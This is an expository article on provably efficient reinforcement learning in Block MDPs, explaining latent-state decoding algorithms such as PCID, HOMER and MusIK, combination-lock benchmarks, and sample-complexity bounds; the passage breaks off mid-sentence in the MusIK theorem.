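# Learning latent state spaces from rich observations with guarantees

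## What does it mean to learn hidden states from rich observations?

Learning latent states from rich observations is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a large, detailed observation, typically a camera image. Its decisions may depend on much less information, such as which room a robot is in and which doors are open. The agent isn't given this smaller description. Theorists study when an algorithm can recover it from the images, how much experience this takes, and what we can then conclude about the real system.

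The usual model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the finite-horizon version, which has S states, A actions, and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, collects a reward, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. After H steps a new episode begins. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the current state, and its value is the average total reward it earns per episode. The agent starts without knowing p and must learn, from episodes alone, a policy whose value is close to the best possible.

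This problem is close to solved when there are few states. A tabular algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, then plans with the resulting frequencies. Such algorithms are judged by their sample complexity, the number of episodes they need to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best value. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

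The S in that formula is the number of states the agent can tell apart, which is far too large when the agent observes images. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. Counts do not carry over between rows, so an image that differs from an earlier one by a single pixel starts with an empty row. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) note in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* that the agent might never receive the same observation twice, in which case no row would ever hold more than one count.

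### The Block MDP

Thousands of different images may show the same room with the same doors open, and they are interchangeable for deciding what to do next. The Block MDP formalizes this idea. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) gave the model its name. The model has a small set of S latent states and two probability rules. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) moves the latent state, as in an ordinary MDP. The emission rule q(x | s) generates an observation x from the current latent state, and the agent sees only x.

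The key assumption, decodability, is that no observation can come from two different latent states. In symbols, the supports of q(· | s) and q(· | s′) are disjoint whenever s ≠ s′, so the observations split into blocks, one for each latent state. It follows that there is a function φ⋆, the true decoder, with φ⋆(x) = s for every observation x that s can emit. The probability of moving from one image to another is then

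P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | φ⋆(x′)) · p(φ⋆(x′) | φ⋆(x), a).

Each transition decodes the current image into its latent state, moves to a new latent state, and draws a new image from that state's block. A Block MDP is therefore still an MDP over images, usually an enormous one, but the part that depends on the agent's actions has only S²A numbers.

Without disjointness, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A single observation may not identify the state, so the agent has to maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over latent states that it updates from the whole history. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot with a camera, where one image does not show the robot's velocity and an obstacle may hide something important. This ambiguity can greatly increase the number of episodes needed for learning. *PAC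 Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) shows that for any learning algorithm, there is a POMDP with only 2H latent states and very few observations on which the algorithm needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes, where A^H is the number of action sequences.

Decodability is a very useful assumption where it is plausible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point to navigation, where the view may identify the agent's position, and to video games, where the pixels may suffice to reconstruct the game's memory. Redefining the observation can make the assumption more plausible. Jiang and colleagues, for example, treat the last four frames of an Atari game as one observation, which recovers information about motion. For simulated walking robots with camera input, experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that perfect decodability may still be too strong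 an assumption.

### The combination lock

Du and colleagues tested their algorithms on an environment they describe as a combination lock. It is small enough to analyse by hand, but most simple methods still fail on it.

The lock has H levels, three latent states per level, and four actions. States 1 and 2 are good, and state 3 is a dead end. From a good state, one action leads to state 1 of the next level, another leads to state 2, and the remaining two lead to state 3. From state 3, every action leads to state 3 again. The actions' effects are assigned at random for each state. Rewards appear only at the last level, where two of the four actions in a good state give a reward with probability one half. In a stochastic variant, the two good actions swap destinations with probability 0.1.

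Half of the actions are good at each level, so 2^H of the 4^H action sequences can earn a reward. An agent that acts at random stays on a good path with probability 2^−H. To complete a good path once, it needs about a thousand episodes for H = 10, about a million for H = 20, and about 10^15 for H = 50. An agent that makes one mistake in fifty steps earns zero, the same as one that fails on the first step. Methods that repeat rewarded actions, with some random actions mixed in, have nothing to repeat until they find a reward. Ordinary Q-learning works this way, and it failed to solve the task within 100,000 episodes for H = 15 and above, even with direct access to the latent states.

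Deliberate exploration takes exponentially fewer attempts, provided that the agent can recognise states. Suppose it already has a way to reach each of the three states at level h. To learn how to reach the states at level h + 1, it must try 3 × 4 = 12 combinations of state and action, each often enough to average out chance. The whole lock therefore takes about 12H combinations, or 600 for H = 50. The number is this small because the exponentially many action sequences all lead to one of only three states at each level.

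The observations hide this fact. In one version of the lock, each observation is a string of H + 3 bits, of which three mark the latent state and the other H are coin flips. For H = 20, each level has three latent states but about three million possible observations, so a table over observations would need about a million times as many rows as a table over latent states. A linear function of the bits recovers the latent state perfectly, but the agent has to find out which bits matter.

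### Choosing among decoders

If the agent had φ⋆, it could replace each image with its latent state and run a tabular algorithm, as Krishnamurthy (2022) explains in *Lecture 12*. If it had images labeled with their latent states, it could learn φ⋆ by supervised learning. It has neither, because the latent states never appear in the data.

The theory gives the learner a decoder class Φ, a set of candidate functions from observations to latent states. In practice, this might be every function that a neural network of a certain shape can represent. Realizability is the assumption that Φ contains φ⋆. The size of the class enters the bounds as log|Φ| by a standard statistical argument. For any single candidate, the probability that a sample gives a badly misleading picture of its error falls exponentially with the sample size. Covering all candidates at once multiplies that probability by |Φ|,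 and increasing the sample size by an amount proportional to log|Φ| offsets this. A class of 2^1000 decoders thus contributes only about 693 to the bound.

This is how a sample complexity can avoid any explicit dependence on the number of observations. The dependence returns if the learner allows every function from n possible observations to S states, because there are S^n such functions and the logarithm of that number is n log S. In *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025) prove that in this unrestricted case, for every algorithm there is a Block MDP on which the algorithm's regret, the reward it loses while learning, grows at least in proportion to n. This holds even among processes that random actions explore well. Block structure alone is therefore not enough to remove the dependence on n. Much of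 the saving comes from prior knowledge, which someone put into the choice of Φ and which realizability assumes to be correct.

### Reaching every state

Much of this work leaves rewards aside at first. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it already has. In the tabular case, this takes about S times as many episodes as learning for one known reward, where S is the number of states, but the data can be used for any later task. This kind of exploration is probably more useful for checking a system's safety, since unsafe states may not be near the rewarding ones.

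To say what good exploration is, write d^π(s) for the probability that policy π reaches latent state s during an episode. Each state has a policy that reaches it most often. The minimum reachability η_min is the probability with which the hardest state to reach can be reached by its own best policy:

η_min = min over s of (max over π of d^π(s)).

In the stochastic lock, η_min is 0.9 regardless of the lock's length, because from either good state some action leads to the desired good state with probability 0.9. This value does not depend on how a randomly acting agent would behave.

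A policy cover is a set of policies that together reach every state about as well as possible. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) defines an (α, ε)-policy cover as a set Ψ that contains, for every state some policy reaches with probability at least ε, a policy that reaches it with at least α times the best possible probability. With α = 1/2, a cover of the stochastic lock needs, for each good state, a policy that reaches it at least 45% of the time. Three policies per level are enough. The agent can run each policy in turn to collect data from all these states, then plan for whatever reward it receives.

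The definition lets the learner ignore states that no policy reaches with probability at least ε. Jin and colleagues justify a similar exemption because such states hardly affect average reward. This argument is sound for reward but poor for safety, since a rare state may be the one that matters.

### Why decoding and exploring depend on each other

An agent needs a decoder to explore, but it can't learn one until it has explored. In *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) treat this loop as the central difficulty.

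The lock shows why exploration and learning to decode depend on each other. An agent that acts at random is in a good state at level 20 with probability 2^−19, or about one in 524,000. A data set of 100,000 random episodes will most likely contain no observation of state 1 or state 2 at that level, so a decoder fitted to those data would have no examples from which to learn to distinguish them from state 3. In the stochastic variant, the agent also cannot reach a good state at that level by memorising a sequence of actions, because the right action at each step depends on which of the two good states it has landed in by chance. It must therefore decode its state at every step. Mhammedi and colleagues conclude that an algorithm has to interleave exploration and learning to decode. Many algorithms do so one level at a time, using the policies for one level to collect the data for the next.

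### Where the setting came from

Krishnamurthy and colleagues were motivated by the fact that theory had good exploration methods for small MDPs, while the methods people used on Atari games did not explore in any such way. Their 2016 paper describes the Block MDP, though not by that name, in an example called "disjoint observations". It also gives an algorithm whose sample complexity does not depend on the number of observations, but only for deterministic transitions.

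Jiang and colleagues removed that restriction later the same year and introduced the Bellman rank. This is the rank of a table with a row for each exploring policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the average difference between the function's prediction at one step and the sum of the reward and its prediction at the next step. In a Block MDP, the Bellman rank is at most the number of latent states. Their algorithm, OLIVE, needs a number of episodes polynomial in the rank, but it has to search through all the candidate functions, which is far too slow for the classes of interest.

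Both algorithms work with predicted rewards and never identify the latent state. Du and colleagues' algorithm learns a decoder that does, and returns it with a table of estimated transitions between latent states and a policy cover. It calls a regression oracle, a supervised-learning routine that the theorem assumes will succeed. This was the important change for verification because it leaves a small, explicit model that someone can examine.

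### What the guarantees promise

A typical theorem in this literature states that, for every Block MDP whose true decoder lies in Φ, the algorithm returns an (α, ε)-policy cover with probability at least 1 − δ, or a policy within ε of the best value if there is a reward. The number of episodes is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log|Φ|, and the user picks the failure probability δ. Researchers call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Some theorems also require η_min to be above zero and need more episodes as it shrinks. A polynomial number of episodes does not guarantee efficient computation. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) prove under a cryptographic assumption that in some Block MDPs exploration is computationally harder than the matching regression problem.

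The guarantee applies to what the algorithm returns at the end, not to what the agent does while exploring. In the lock, a thorough explorer visits the dead end on purpose. The guarantee also allows the decoder to make mistakes. Du and colleagues prove that, up to a renaming of the states, their decoder is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε_f of each latent state's observations, weighted by how often they occur. The theorem does not identify which observations the decoder gets wrong.

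## How can an algorithm find states that it never sees?

Two images of the same room can differ in almost every pixel, so comparing images directly is a poor way to group them by latent state. PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding), the algorithm of Du and colleagues, compares their histories instead. Images from the same latent state follow the same mix of earlier states and actions. The agent has a record of the action it just took, and if it already has a good decoder for the previous level, it can nearly always identify the state in which it took that action. This pair of state and action can serve as a label for the new image, which makes supervised learning possible.

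### Backward probabilities

Suppose that the agent has arrived in latent state s′. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from state s by action a is

b(s, a | s′) = p(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a) / Σ p(s′ | s̃, ã) ν(s̃, ã),

where ν(s, a) is the share of the data in which the previous pair was (s, a), and the sum runs over all pairs (s̃, ã). Listing these probabilities for every pair gives the backward probability vector b(s′), which PCID uses as a fingerprint of s′.

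For example, let the previous level have two states, u and v, with two actions each, L and R, and let all four pairs be equally common. From u, action L leads to s1 with probability 0.9 and to s2 with probability 0.1, while R does the reverse. From v, both actions lead to s3. The expected counts in 1,000 episodes are:

| New state | after (u, L) | after (u, R) | after (v, L) | after (v, R) | Backward vector |
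|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 225 | 25 | 0 | 0 | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) |
| s2 | 25 | 225 | 0 | 0 | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

PCID compares two vectors by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The vectors of s1 and s2 are 1.6 apart, and each is at the maximum distance of 2 from the vector of s3.

The agent can't fill in this table because it doesn't know which row an image belongs to, but it can still learn the vectors. PCID writes each label as a vector with a 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 elsewhere, and fits a function g from new images to vectors by least squares. Among the 250 images from s1, 225 have the label (1, 0, 0, 0) and 25 have the label (0, 1, 0, 0). If g assigns the same vector v to all of them, its average squared error is ‖v − b(s1)‖² plus a term that does not depend on v. The error is therefore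 smallest when v is the average label, (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which equals b(s1).

In a Block MDP, a more flexible g cannot do better by using details of the individual image. Once s′ is fixed, the emission rule draws the image independently of how the agent got there, so these details carry no further information about the previous pair. Du and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, every least-squares solution assigns the vector b(s′) to all images from s′. Their result requires a form of realizability, meaning that the function class G that PCID searches must contain a function that is constant on each block and takes the right values there.

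### One level at a time

PCID assumes a single, known start state, so the first level needs no decoder. For every later level h it goes through five steps:

1. Pick a random policy from the cover for level h − 1, run it, take a random action, and record the decoded previous state, the action and the new image. Repeat this many times.
2. Fit g to these records by least squares, using the regression oracle.
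3. Apply g to a fresh batch of images and cluster the resulting vectors. PCID takes any vector as the center of a cluster, removes all vectors within a distance τ of it, and continues until none are left. Each cluster counts as one latent state, and the new decoder sends an image to the nearest center.
4. Run more episodes, decode both ends of the last transition, and estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
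5. For each cluster, compute the policy that is most likely to reach it according to the estimated probabilities. These policies are the cover for level h.

In the last step, the algorithm plans from the first level every time. Adding one action to the known policies for level h − 1 would take less work but can miss the best policy. Misra and colleagues give an example with three states at the second level and a target at the third. The best policy for reaching the target begins with an action that none of the best policies for reaching the three second-level states would take.

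A wrong decoder at one level puts wrong labels into the regression at the next, but Du and colleagues show that the errors need not grow quickly. If each decoder is wrong on at most a fraction ε_f of any state's images, and the estimated transition probabilities from each state and action are off by at most ε_p in total, PCID's policy for a state reaches it with a probability within 2H(ε_f + ε_p) of the best possible, so the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon H. However, the proof requires ε_f to be very small from the start.

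### When two fingerprints coincide

If both actions in u instead lead to s1 or s2 with equal probability, both states have the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and PCID puts their images into one cluster. More data will not help, because the true vectors are identical. Visiting u and v in different proportions will not help either. Du and colleagues prove that if two states have the same vector when all previous pairs are equally common, they have the same vector under any other mix.

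The merger matters if s1 and s2 require different actions later. Suppose L is the right action in s1 and R in s2. PCID's policies receive only the decoded state, so they have to take the same action in both and will be wrong half the time. If this happens at every level, the probability of staying on the right path falls as 2^−H, which is no better than guessing randomly between two actions.

Du and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a positive separation margin γ, the smallest L1 distance between the backward vectors of two states at the same level, computed with all previous pairs equally common. This condition restricts the environment's transitions but leaves the emission rule free, which is useful because few people would know how to describe the distribution of camera images from a room. But the user can't check the condition in advance without knowing the latent transitions.

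Even with a large margin, two states can be hard to tell apart if some previous states are hard to reach. Another of their examples has one action and two previous states, w1 and w2. From w1 the agent goes to s1 or s2 with equal probability, and from w2 it goes to s1 with probability 0.1 and to s2 with probability 0.9. Only arrivals from w2 distinguish s1 from s2. If w1 and w2 are equally common in the data, the vectors are about 0.95 apart. If w2 makes up one episode in a thousand, the distance drops to about 0.003, and the regression must be far more accurate to detect it.

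### What the theorem asks for

Du and colleagues write M for the largest number of latent states at any one level and K for the number of actions. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PCID returns at most MH policies, and that for every latent state one of them reaches it with at least the best possible probability minus ε. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regression at each level takes

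M⁴K⁴H log|G| / (ε η_min³ γ²)

episodes, and the counting step takes M²KH² / (η_min ε²). The user isn't free to choose a large ε to save data, though, because the theorem holds only if ε is at most of the order η_min³γ / (M⁴K³H). With the largest permitted ε, the regression needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/(η_min⁶γ³). If the hardest state becomes half as easy to reach, the bound grows 64-fold.

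The proof sets PCID's clustering threshold to τ = γη_min/(30MK), a tenth of the separation γη_min/(3MK) that it guarantees between the vectors in PCID's own data. The theorem as printed omits the factor η_min from τ. When η_min is below 0.1, the printed threshold exceeds the guaranteed separation and PCID could merge states that the proof keeps apart, so implementations should probably use the proof's value.

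The problem is easier when the latent transitions are deterministic. Each pair of state and action then leads to exactly one new state, so no pair appears in two backward vectors and γ is 2. A fixed sequence of actions can reach each reachable state with certainty, so η_min is 1. PCID has a simpler version for this case. It repeats an action sequence many times. The final images all come from the same latent state, so it averages their predicted vectors before clustering, which removes much of the noise. It needs about M²K²H log|G| episodes and returns policies that reach every state with probability one. For a deterministic lock with three states per level, four actions and 20 levels, that is about 2,900 log|G| episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This version doesn't build a decoder because it can act without one.

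### The test on the lock

The stochastic combination lock suits PCID well because every state is easy to reach and the margin γ is 1.6, as in the worked example. Du and colleagues tested PCID on the version with random bits, called Lock-Bernoulli, using linear functions for g. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning and Q-learning with a near-optimal exploration method, both of which read the latent state directly. They counted a lock as solved once the average reward reached half the best possible value.

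PCID needed about five times as many episodes as the near-optimal learner at every lock length the researchers tried, which seems a modest increase for an algorithm that can't see the states. Its episode count grew almost linearly with H, more slowly than the theorem suggests. Ordinary Q-learning needed 170,000 episodes to solve the lock of length 15, so it succeeded only when the researchers raised its limit of 100,000.

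The experiment doesn't test the theorem's numbers. For the stochastic lock with H = 20, the best setting used 300 episodes per level, or 6,000 in all. For the same lock, the bound gives about 2 × 10^10 × log|G| episodes per level for the regression alone, leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors. The implementation also reused one batch of data for all steps and replaced the clustering routine with k-means, a standard method that takes the number of clusters as an input. The researchers gave it the correct number, three. In a separate check, PCID still worked when this number was too large but failed when it was too small, because it then could not represent all the states.

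### Real and fake transitions

Misra and colleagues designed HOMER to work without the separation margin. At each level, HOMER samples two transitions, (x₁, a₁, x₁′) and (x₂, a₂, x₂′). For each one, it runs a randomly chosen policy from the previous cover and then takes a random action. With equal probability, it stores either (x₁, a₁, x₁′), labeled real, or (x₁, a₁, x₂′), labeled fake. A classifier then learns to predict the label.

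The classifier has a bottleneck. One decoder reduces the earlier image to one of N values, another does the same for the later image, and the final prediction depends only on these two values and the action. The classifier can predict well only if the decoders preserve the information that determines how likely each outcome is after each situation.

The best possible classifier is easy to derive. Given an earlier image from state s and an action a, a real transition ends in an image x′ from state s′ with probability q(x′ | s′) p(s′ | s, a). In a fake transition, the probability is q(x′ | s′) ρ(s′), where ρ(s′) is the share of all outcomes that come from s′. Since real and fake examples are equally common, the probability that the transition is real is

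f(x, a, x′) = p(s′ | s, a) / (p(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′)).

The emission probability has canceled, so all images from one latent state get the same value. In the worked example, an image from s1 gets 0.78 after (u, L), 0.29 after (u, R) and 0 after v. An image from s2 gets 0.29, 0.78 and 0.

These numbers carry the same information as the backward vectors, because the odds f/(1 − f) equal p(s′ | s, a)/ρ(s′), which is b(s, a | s′)/ν(s, a). HOMER's decoder for the later image can therefore merge two states that have the same backward vector, as PCID does. HOMER does not need the margin because this merger no longer does any harm.

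### Kinematic inseparability

Misra and colleagues call two observations backward kinematically inseparable if the preceding observation and action have the same probabilities given either one, however often each earlier observation and action appear in the data. They prove that if one policy reaches the first observation k times as often as another policy does, it also reaches the second k times as often. A policy that is best for reaching one is therefore best for reaching the other, so an algorithm can explore just as well by treating them as a single target.

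PCID goes wrong because it also uses the merged state as the input to its policies. HOMER's policies take the image itself as input, so they can choose L in s1 and R in s2 even when the decoder gives both states the same value. To find such a policy, HOMER gives an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a chosen decoder value at level h and optimizes the policy from the last step backward. For each step t, it uses the cover to reach a variety of states at that step, tries a random action, and follows the policies already learned for the later steps. A supervised routine then learns which action led to the most reward for each kind of image.

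The decoder for the earlier image groups observations that are forward inseparable, meaning that each action leads to the same distribution of next observations from all of them. Two observations are kinematically inseparable if they are inseparable in both directions. HOMER combines its two decoders to obtain this finer grouping, which is the one to use for modeling the latent transitions.

Observations from the same latent state are always inseparable in both directions, so the grouping needs at most S groups and can have fewer. For example, Misra and colleagues describe a state whose images fall into two sets, one covering 80% of them and the other 20%. Treating the two sets as separate latent states with the same future would predict exactly the same data, so no experiment could rule it out. The researchers call the version without such redundant states the canonical form, and it is the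 most that any learner could recover.

HOMER's theorem does not involve γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, HOMER finds, for every latent state, a policy that reaches it at least half as often as any policy can, and also a policy whose value is within ε of the best for a given reward. The number of episodes is polynomial in N, A, H, 1/η_min, 1/ε and the logarithms of the sizes of two function classes. The user must supply a lower bound on η_min and a value of N that is at least the number of inseparable groups. Misra and colleagues suggest trying larger N and smaller reachability bounds until the final policy stops improving, but the theorem does not cover this stopping rule.

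HOMER makes a stronger assumption than PCID about the functions that the user chooses. It needs a decoder class rich enough for the classifier, and it also needs a complete policy class. This means that, for every artificial reward and every way of acting later in the episode, the class contains a policy that chooses the best action at every observation. PCID gets its policies by planning in a small table, so it doesn't need this condition. HOMER replaces an assumption about the environment with one about function classes, which is usually a good trade because the user can enlarge a function class but can't change how the environment works.

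### A lock with odds of 10^−100

Misra and colleagues built a harder lock to test this difference. It has 100 levels and 10 actions, with two good states and one dead end per level. Each good state has one good action, which leads to either of the next two good states with equal probability. Random actions succeed with probability 10^−100. A fixed sequence of actions does little better, because the two good states need different actions at about 90 of the 100 levels. The agent also receives a reward of 5 at the end but a small penalty for each step from one good state to the next, so a short-sighted learner heads for the dead end.

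The two good states at a level have identical backward vectors, so γ is zero. PCID failed even on a lock with three levels, as the theory would suggest. PPO, a widely used policy-learning method, also failed at three levels, and DQN, the deep-learning version of Q-learning, failed at six. PPO with a bonus for novel observations solved 25 levels but not 50. HOMER solved every length up to 100. At 100 levels, it needed about 6.5 million episodes to bring its average return to half the best value. The researchers ran each method five times, with a limit of 10 million episodes, and reported the median.

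The effect of N supports the inseparability explanation. HOMER failed with N = 1 but succeeded with N = 2, even though each level has three latent states, because the two good states can share a value for exploration. Raising N to 4 increased the number of episodes by only about 2%. By combining both decoders, HOMER also recovered the three separate states and estimated their transition probabilities to within 0.03. The test is slightly outside the theory's assumptions because the researchers added Gaussian noise to the observations, so two states can occasionally produce the same observation.

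The blog post *HOMER* (2020) argues that a guarantee helps a developer even when the algorithm fails, because at least one of its assumptions must then be false and the developer can look for it. PCID's failure on this lock is a good example. But the argument only works if the algorithm received as many episodes as its theorem requires. Practical runs use far fewer, so a failure may only mean that the algorithm had too little data.

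### Why simpler objectives can merge different states

Many practical systems learn a compact description of images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Misra and colleagues give an example in which the best autoencoder discards the latent state. There are two states, and each observation is a string of bits. The first bit gives the state and the others are coin flips. Suppose the autoencoder can store only one bit, which is enough to identify the state, and one state occurs 90% of the time. If it omits the state bit, it can predict the more common state and be wrong 10% of the time. If it omits a coin flip, its prediction is wrong half the time. It therefore reconstructs observations best by storing a coin flip instead of the state. The rarer a state is, the less omitting it increases the reconstruction error, which is a problem for a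 method meant to find rare states.

Another common approach is to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it. This removes noise unrelated to the agent, but it may also remove differences between states. For example, suppose a building has a west and an east wing, and each episode starts in a random wing. One action takes the agent upstairs and the other takes it downstairs, without changing wings. The agent's new floor is enough to identify the action, so a perfect predictor can give the upper floors of both wings the same code. In an example with this structure, Misra and colleagues show that this merger can spoil later exploration. The predictor also merges two states at the next time step, and a policy can then reach the merged pair in every episode without ever visiting one of the two states.

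HOMER's fake transitions prevent this mistake. Some of them combine an image of the west wing, the action of going upstairs, and an image of the upper floor in the east wing. No real transition looks like that, so the classifier has to tell the wings apart to label it correctly. An action predictor is trained only on real transitions and is never penalized for confusing the wings. Mhammedi and colleagues still predict actions but use observations several steps apart, which reveals more of the differences between states.

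Predicting the next latent state from the current one can also fail. If the decoder maps every image to the same value, the next value is perfectly predictable, but the decoder no longer distinguishes any states. As Misra and colleagues point out, all of these are worst-case examples, and the same objectives may work well in many environments. But a low training loss on any of them does not guarantee that the learner has kept the states apart.

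## How many samples do the algorithms need?

HOMER's theorem requires a polynomial number of episodes, but that number can still be very large. Mhammedi and colleagues compare the bounds of six algorithms for Block MDPs: HOMER, OLIVE, MOFFLE (Modi and colleagues, 2021), Rep-UCB (Uehara and colleagues, 2022), BRIEE (Zhang, Song and colleagues, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, 2022), and their own MusIK (Multi-step Inverse Kinematics). In the table, L is log|Φ|, and L′ is the log of the size of a class of emission models, which only Rep-UCB needs. The bounds omit constants and other logarithmic factors.

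| Algorithm | Strategy | Episodes | Needs η_min > 0 | Computationally efficient | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | Optimism | A²H³S³L / ε² | No | No | Policy for one reward |
| Rep-UCB | Optimism | A²H⁵S⁴(L + L′) / ε² | No | Yes | Policy for one reward |
| BRIEE | Optimism | A¹⁴H⁹S⁸L / ε⁴ | No | Yes | Mixture of policies for one reward |
| MOFFLE | Covers | A¹³H⁸S⁷L / min(ε²η_min, η_min⁵) | Yes | Yes | Exploratory policies |
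| HOMER | Covers | AHS⁶(S²A³ + L) / min(ε², η_min³) | Yes | Yes | Policy cover and decoders |
| MusIK | Covers | A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + L) / ε² | No | Yes | Policy cover |

The powers of S, A and H determine how quickly each bound grows with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of latent states multiplies OLIVE's bound by 8, BRIEE's by 256 and MusIK's by at least 1,024. Doubling the number of actions multiplies MusIK's bound by at most 8, but BRIEE's by about 16,000.

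Small differences between these exponents mean little, because the bounds use different conventions. Zhang and colleagues count the latent states at a single step, so a lock with three states at each of 100 levels has S = 3. Mhammedi and colleagues treat states at different levels as different states, so the same lock has S = 300. Zhang and colleagues also cap the total reward of an episode at 1, while Mhammedi and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step. OLIVE's entry is SA times its original bound, because Zhang and colleagues adapted it to decoder classes.

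In most rows, the bound is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the accuracy ε quadruples it. For BRIEE, halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. No algorithm can have a better rate than 1/ε², for the same reason that it takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell a coin with a success probability of 0.5 from one with 0.5 + ε. Mhammedi and colleagues take this lower bound from ordinary MDPs, which are Block MDPs with visible states.

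For HOMER and MOFFLE, η_min can matter more than ε. If the hardest state to reach has η_min = 0.01, HOMER's denominator is the smaller of ε² and one millionth, so accepting an ε larger than 0.001 does not lower HOMER's sample bound. If η_min is zero, neither algorithm has a guarantee. With η_min fixed, both bounds grow at the optimal rate as ε shrinks.

Rep-UCB needs a class of emission models that contains the true one. For a robot with a camera, such a model must give the probability of every possible image in every latent state, so it is usually much harder to describe than a decoder. The other five algorithms are "model-free", meaning they don't need this class. The column on computational efficiency assumes that certain optimization problems, such as regression, are solvable. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) notes that how much computation Block MDPs require is a much subtler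 question than how many samples they require.

### Optimism and policy covers

An optimistic agent acts as if the parts of the environment it is unsure about were good, so it either earns reward or learns something about them. In a tabular MDP, the agent can do this by adding a bonus to the reward for each action in each state, and shrinking the bonus as it tries that action there more often. In a Block MDP, the agent doesn't see the state, so it can't count these tries directly.

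OLIVE explores without counting visits to states. It keeps all candidate value functions that are consistent with its data and runs the policy of the one that predicts the highest value. If the policy earns the predicted value, it is close to optimal, because no remaining candidate predicts more. Otherwise, the new data rule out that candidate and others with similar errors. The low Bellman rank limits how often this can happen, so OLIVE needs few episodes. However, finding the candidate with the highest predicted value means satisfying constraints at all H steps at once, which Zhang and colleagues point out is intractable even for tabular MDPs. Rep-UCB and BRIEE instead learn a decoder and compute bonuses from the number of visits to each decoded state.

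HOMER and MusIK build policy covers level by level, as PCID does, instead of using optimism. Each cover depends on data collected with the earlier ones, so losses in coverage can multiply. Suppose that at every level, the new cover reached states only half as often as it could from the states that the previous cover reaches. After 50 levels, the agent would reach some states about 10^15 times less often than it could.

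Minimum reachability prevents this. If η_min is above zero, the learner can collect enough data to keep its loss relative to the best policy, rather than the previous cover, below η_min/2. Each new cover then reaches every state at least half as often as the best policy for that state, and the errors do not multiply. Without the assumption, some state may be reachable only once in a billion episodes. The data will probably contain no images of that state, so the decoder may label its images arbitrarily, and policies that pass through it may fail. One state this rare hardly matters, but before MusIK, nobody had proved that a level-by-level method could stop such failures from building up. Zhang and colleagues consider minimum reachability a strong assumption because nobody can guarantee or verify it.

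### How MusIK works

MusIK builds its policy covers in order, from level 2 to level H. To build the cover for level h, it works backward from level t = h − 1 to level 1. At each t it already has S partial policies that lead from level t + 1 to level h. It repeats the first three of the following steps many times before going on to the last two:

1. Roll in: run a random policy from the cover for level t and record the image x_t.
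2. Take a random action a.
3. Roll out: pick a random index j between 1 and S, follow partial policy j up to level h, and record the image x_h.
4. Fit a decoder φ and a table f that together predict the pair (a, j) from φ(x_t) and φ(x_h).
5. Compose new partial policies, one for each decoded value i at level h. Policy i decodes the image at level t, looks up the pair (a, j) that f makes most likely given i, takes action a, and then follows the old partial policy j.

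At t = h − 1, nothing is left to roll out, so the index carries no information. When t reaches 1, the policies run from the start to level h and together form the cover for that level.

Predicting the past is useful here because the agent chose a and j uniformly at random. By Bayes' rule,

P(a, j | s_t, s_h) = P(s_h | s_t, a, j) / Σ P(s_h | s_t, ã, j̃),

where the sum runs over all pairs (ã, j̃). The denominator is the same for every pair, so the pair that best explains an arrival in s_h is also the pair most likely to lead there. Suppose that four combinations of action and roll-out reach a target with probabilities 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The ideal predictions are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, in the same order. MusIK can therefore find the best way to reach a state without an artificial reward like HOMER's.

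It has to predict the index because the labels of latent states are arbitrary. The decoder for t may give label 1 to a state that the decoder for t + 1 labeled 2. The predicted j identifies which old partial policy leads to the state now labeled i. The composed policy needs memory because the image at level t determines what the agent does at later levels.

Longer gaps between the two images also fix the main flaw of ordinary action prediction, which could merge the two wings of a building because the floor alone reveals the last action. If an earlier action took the agent into one of the wings, a decoder has to tell the wings apart to predict that action from the final image. It also has to tell the floors apart to predict which partial policy the agent followed.

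### What the theorem promises

Theorem 3.2 of Mhammedi and colleagues assumes only realizability. Let n be the number of episodes at each backward step, and let n be at least a constant times

A²S¹⁰H²(AS³ log n + log(|Φ|H²/δ)) / ε².

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, MusIK returns a (1/4, ε)-policy cover for every level. With H levels and up to H backward steps for each, the total number of episodes is about

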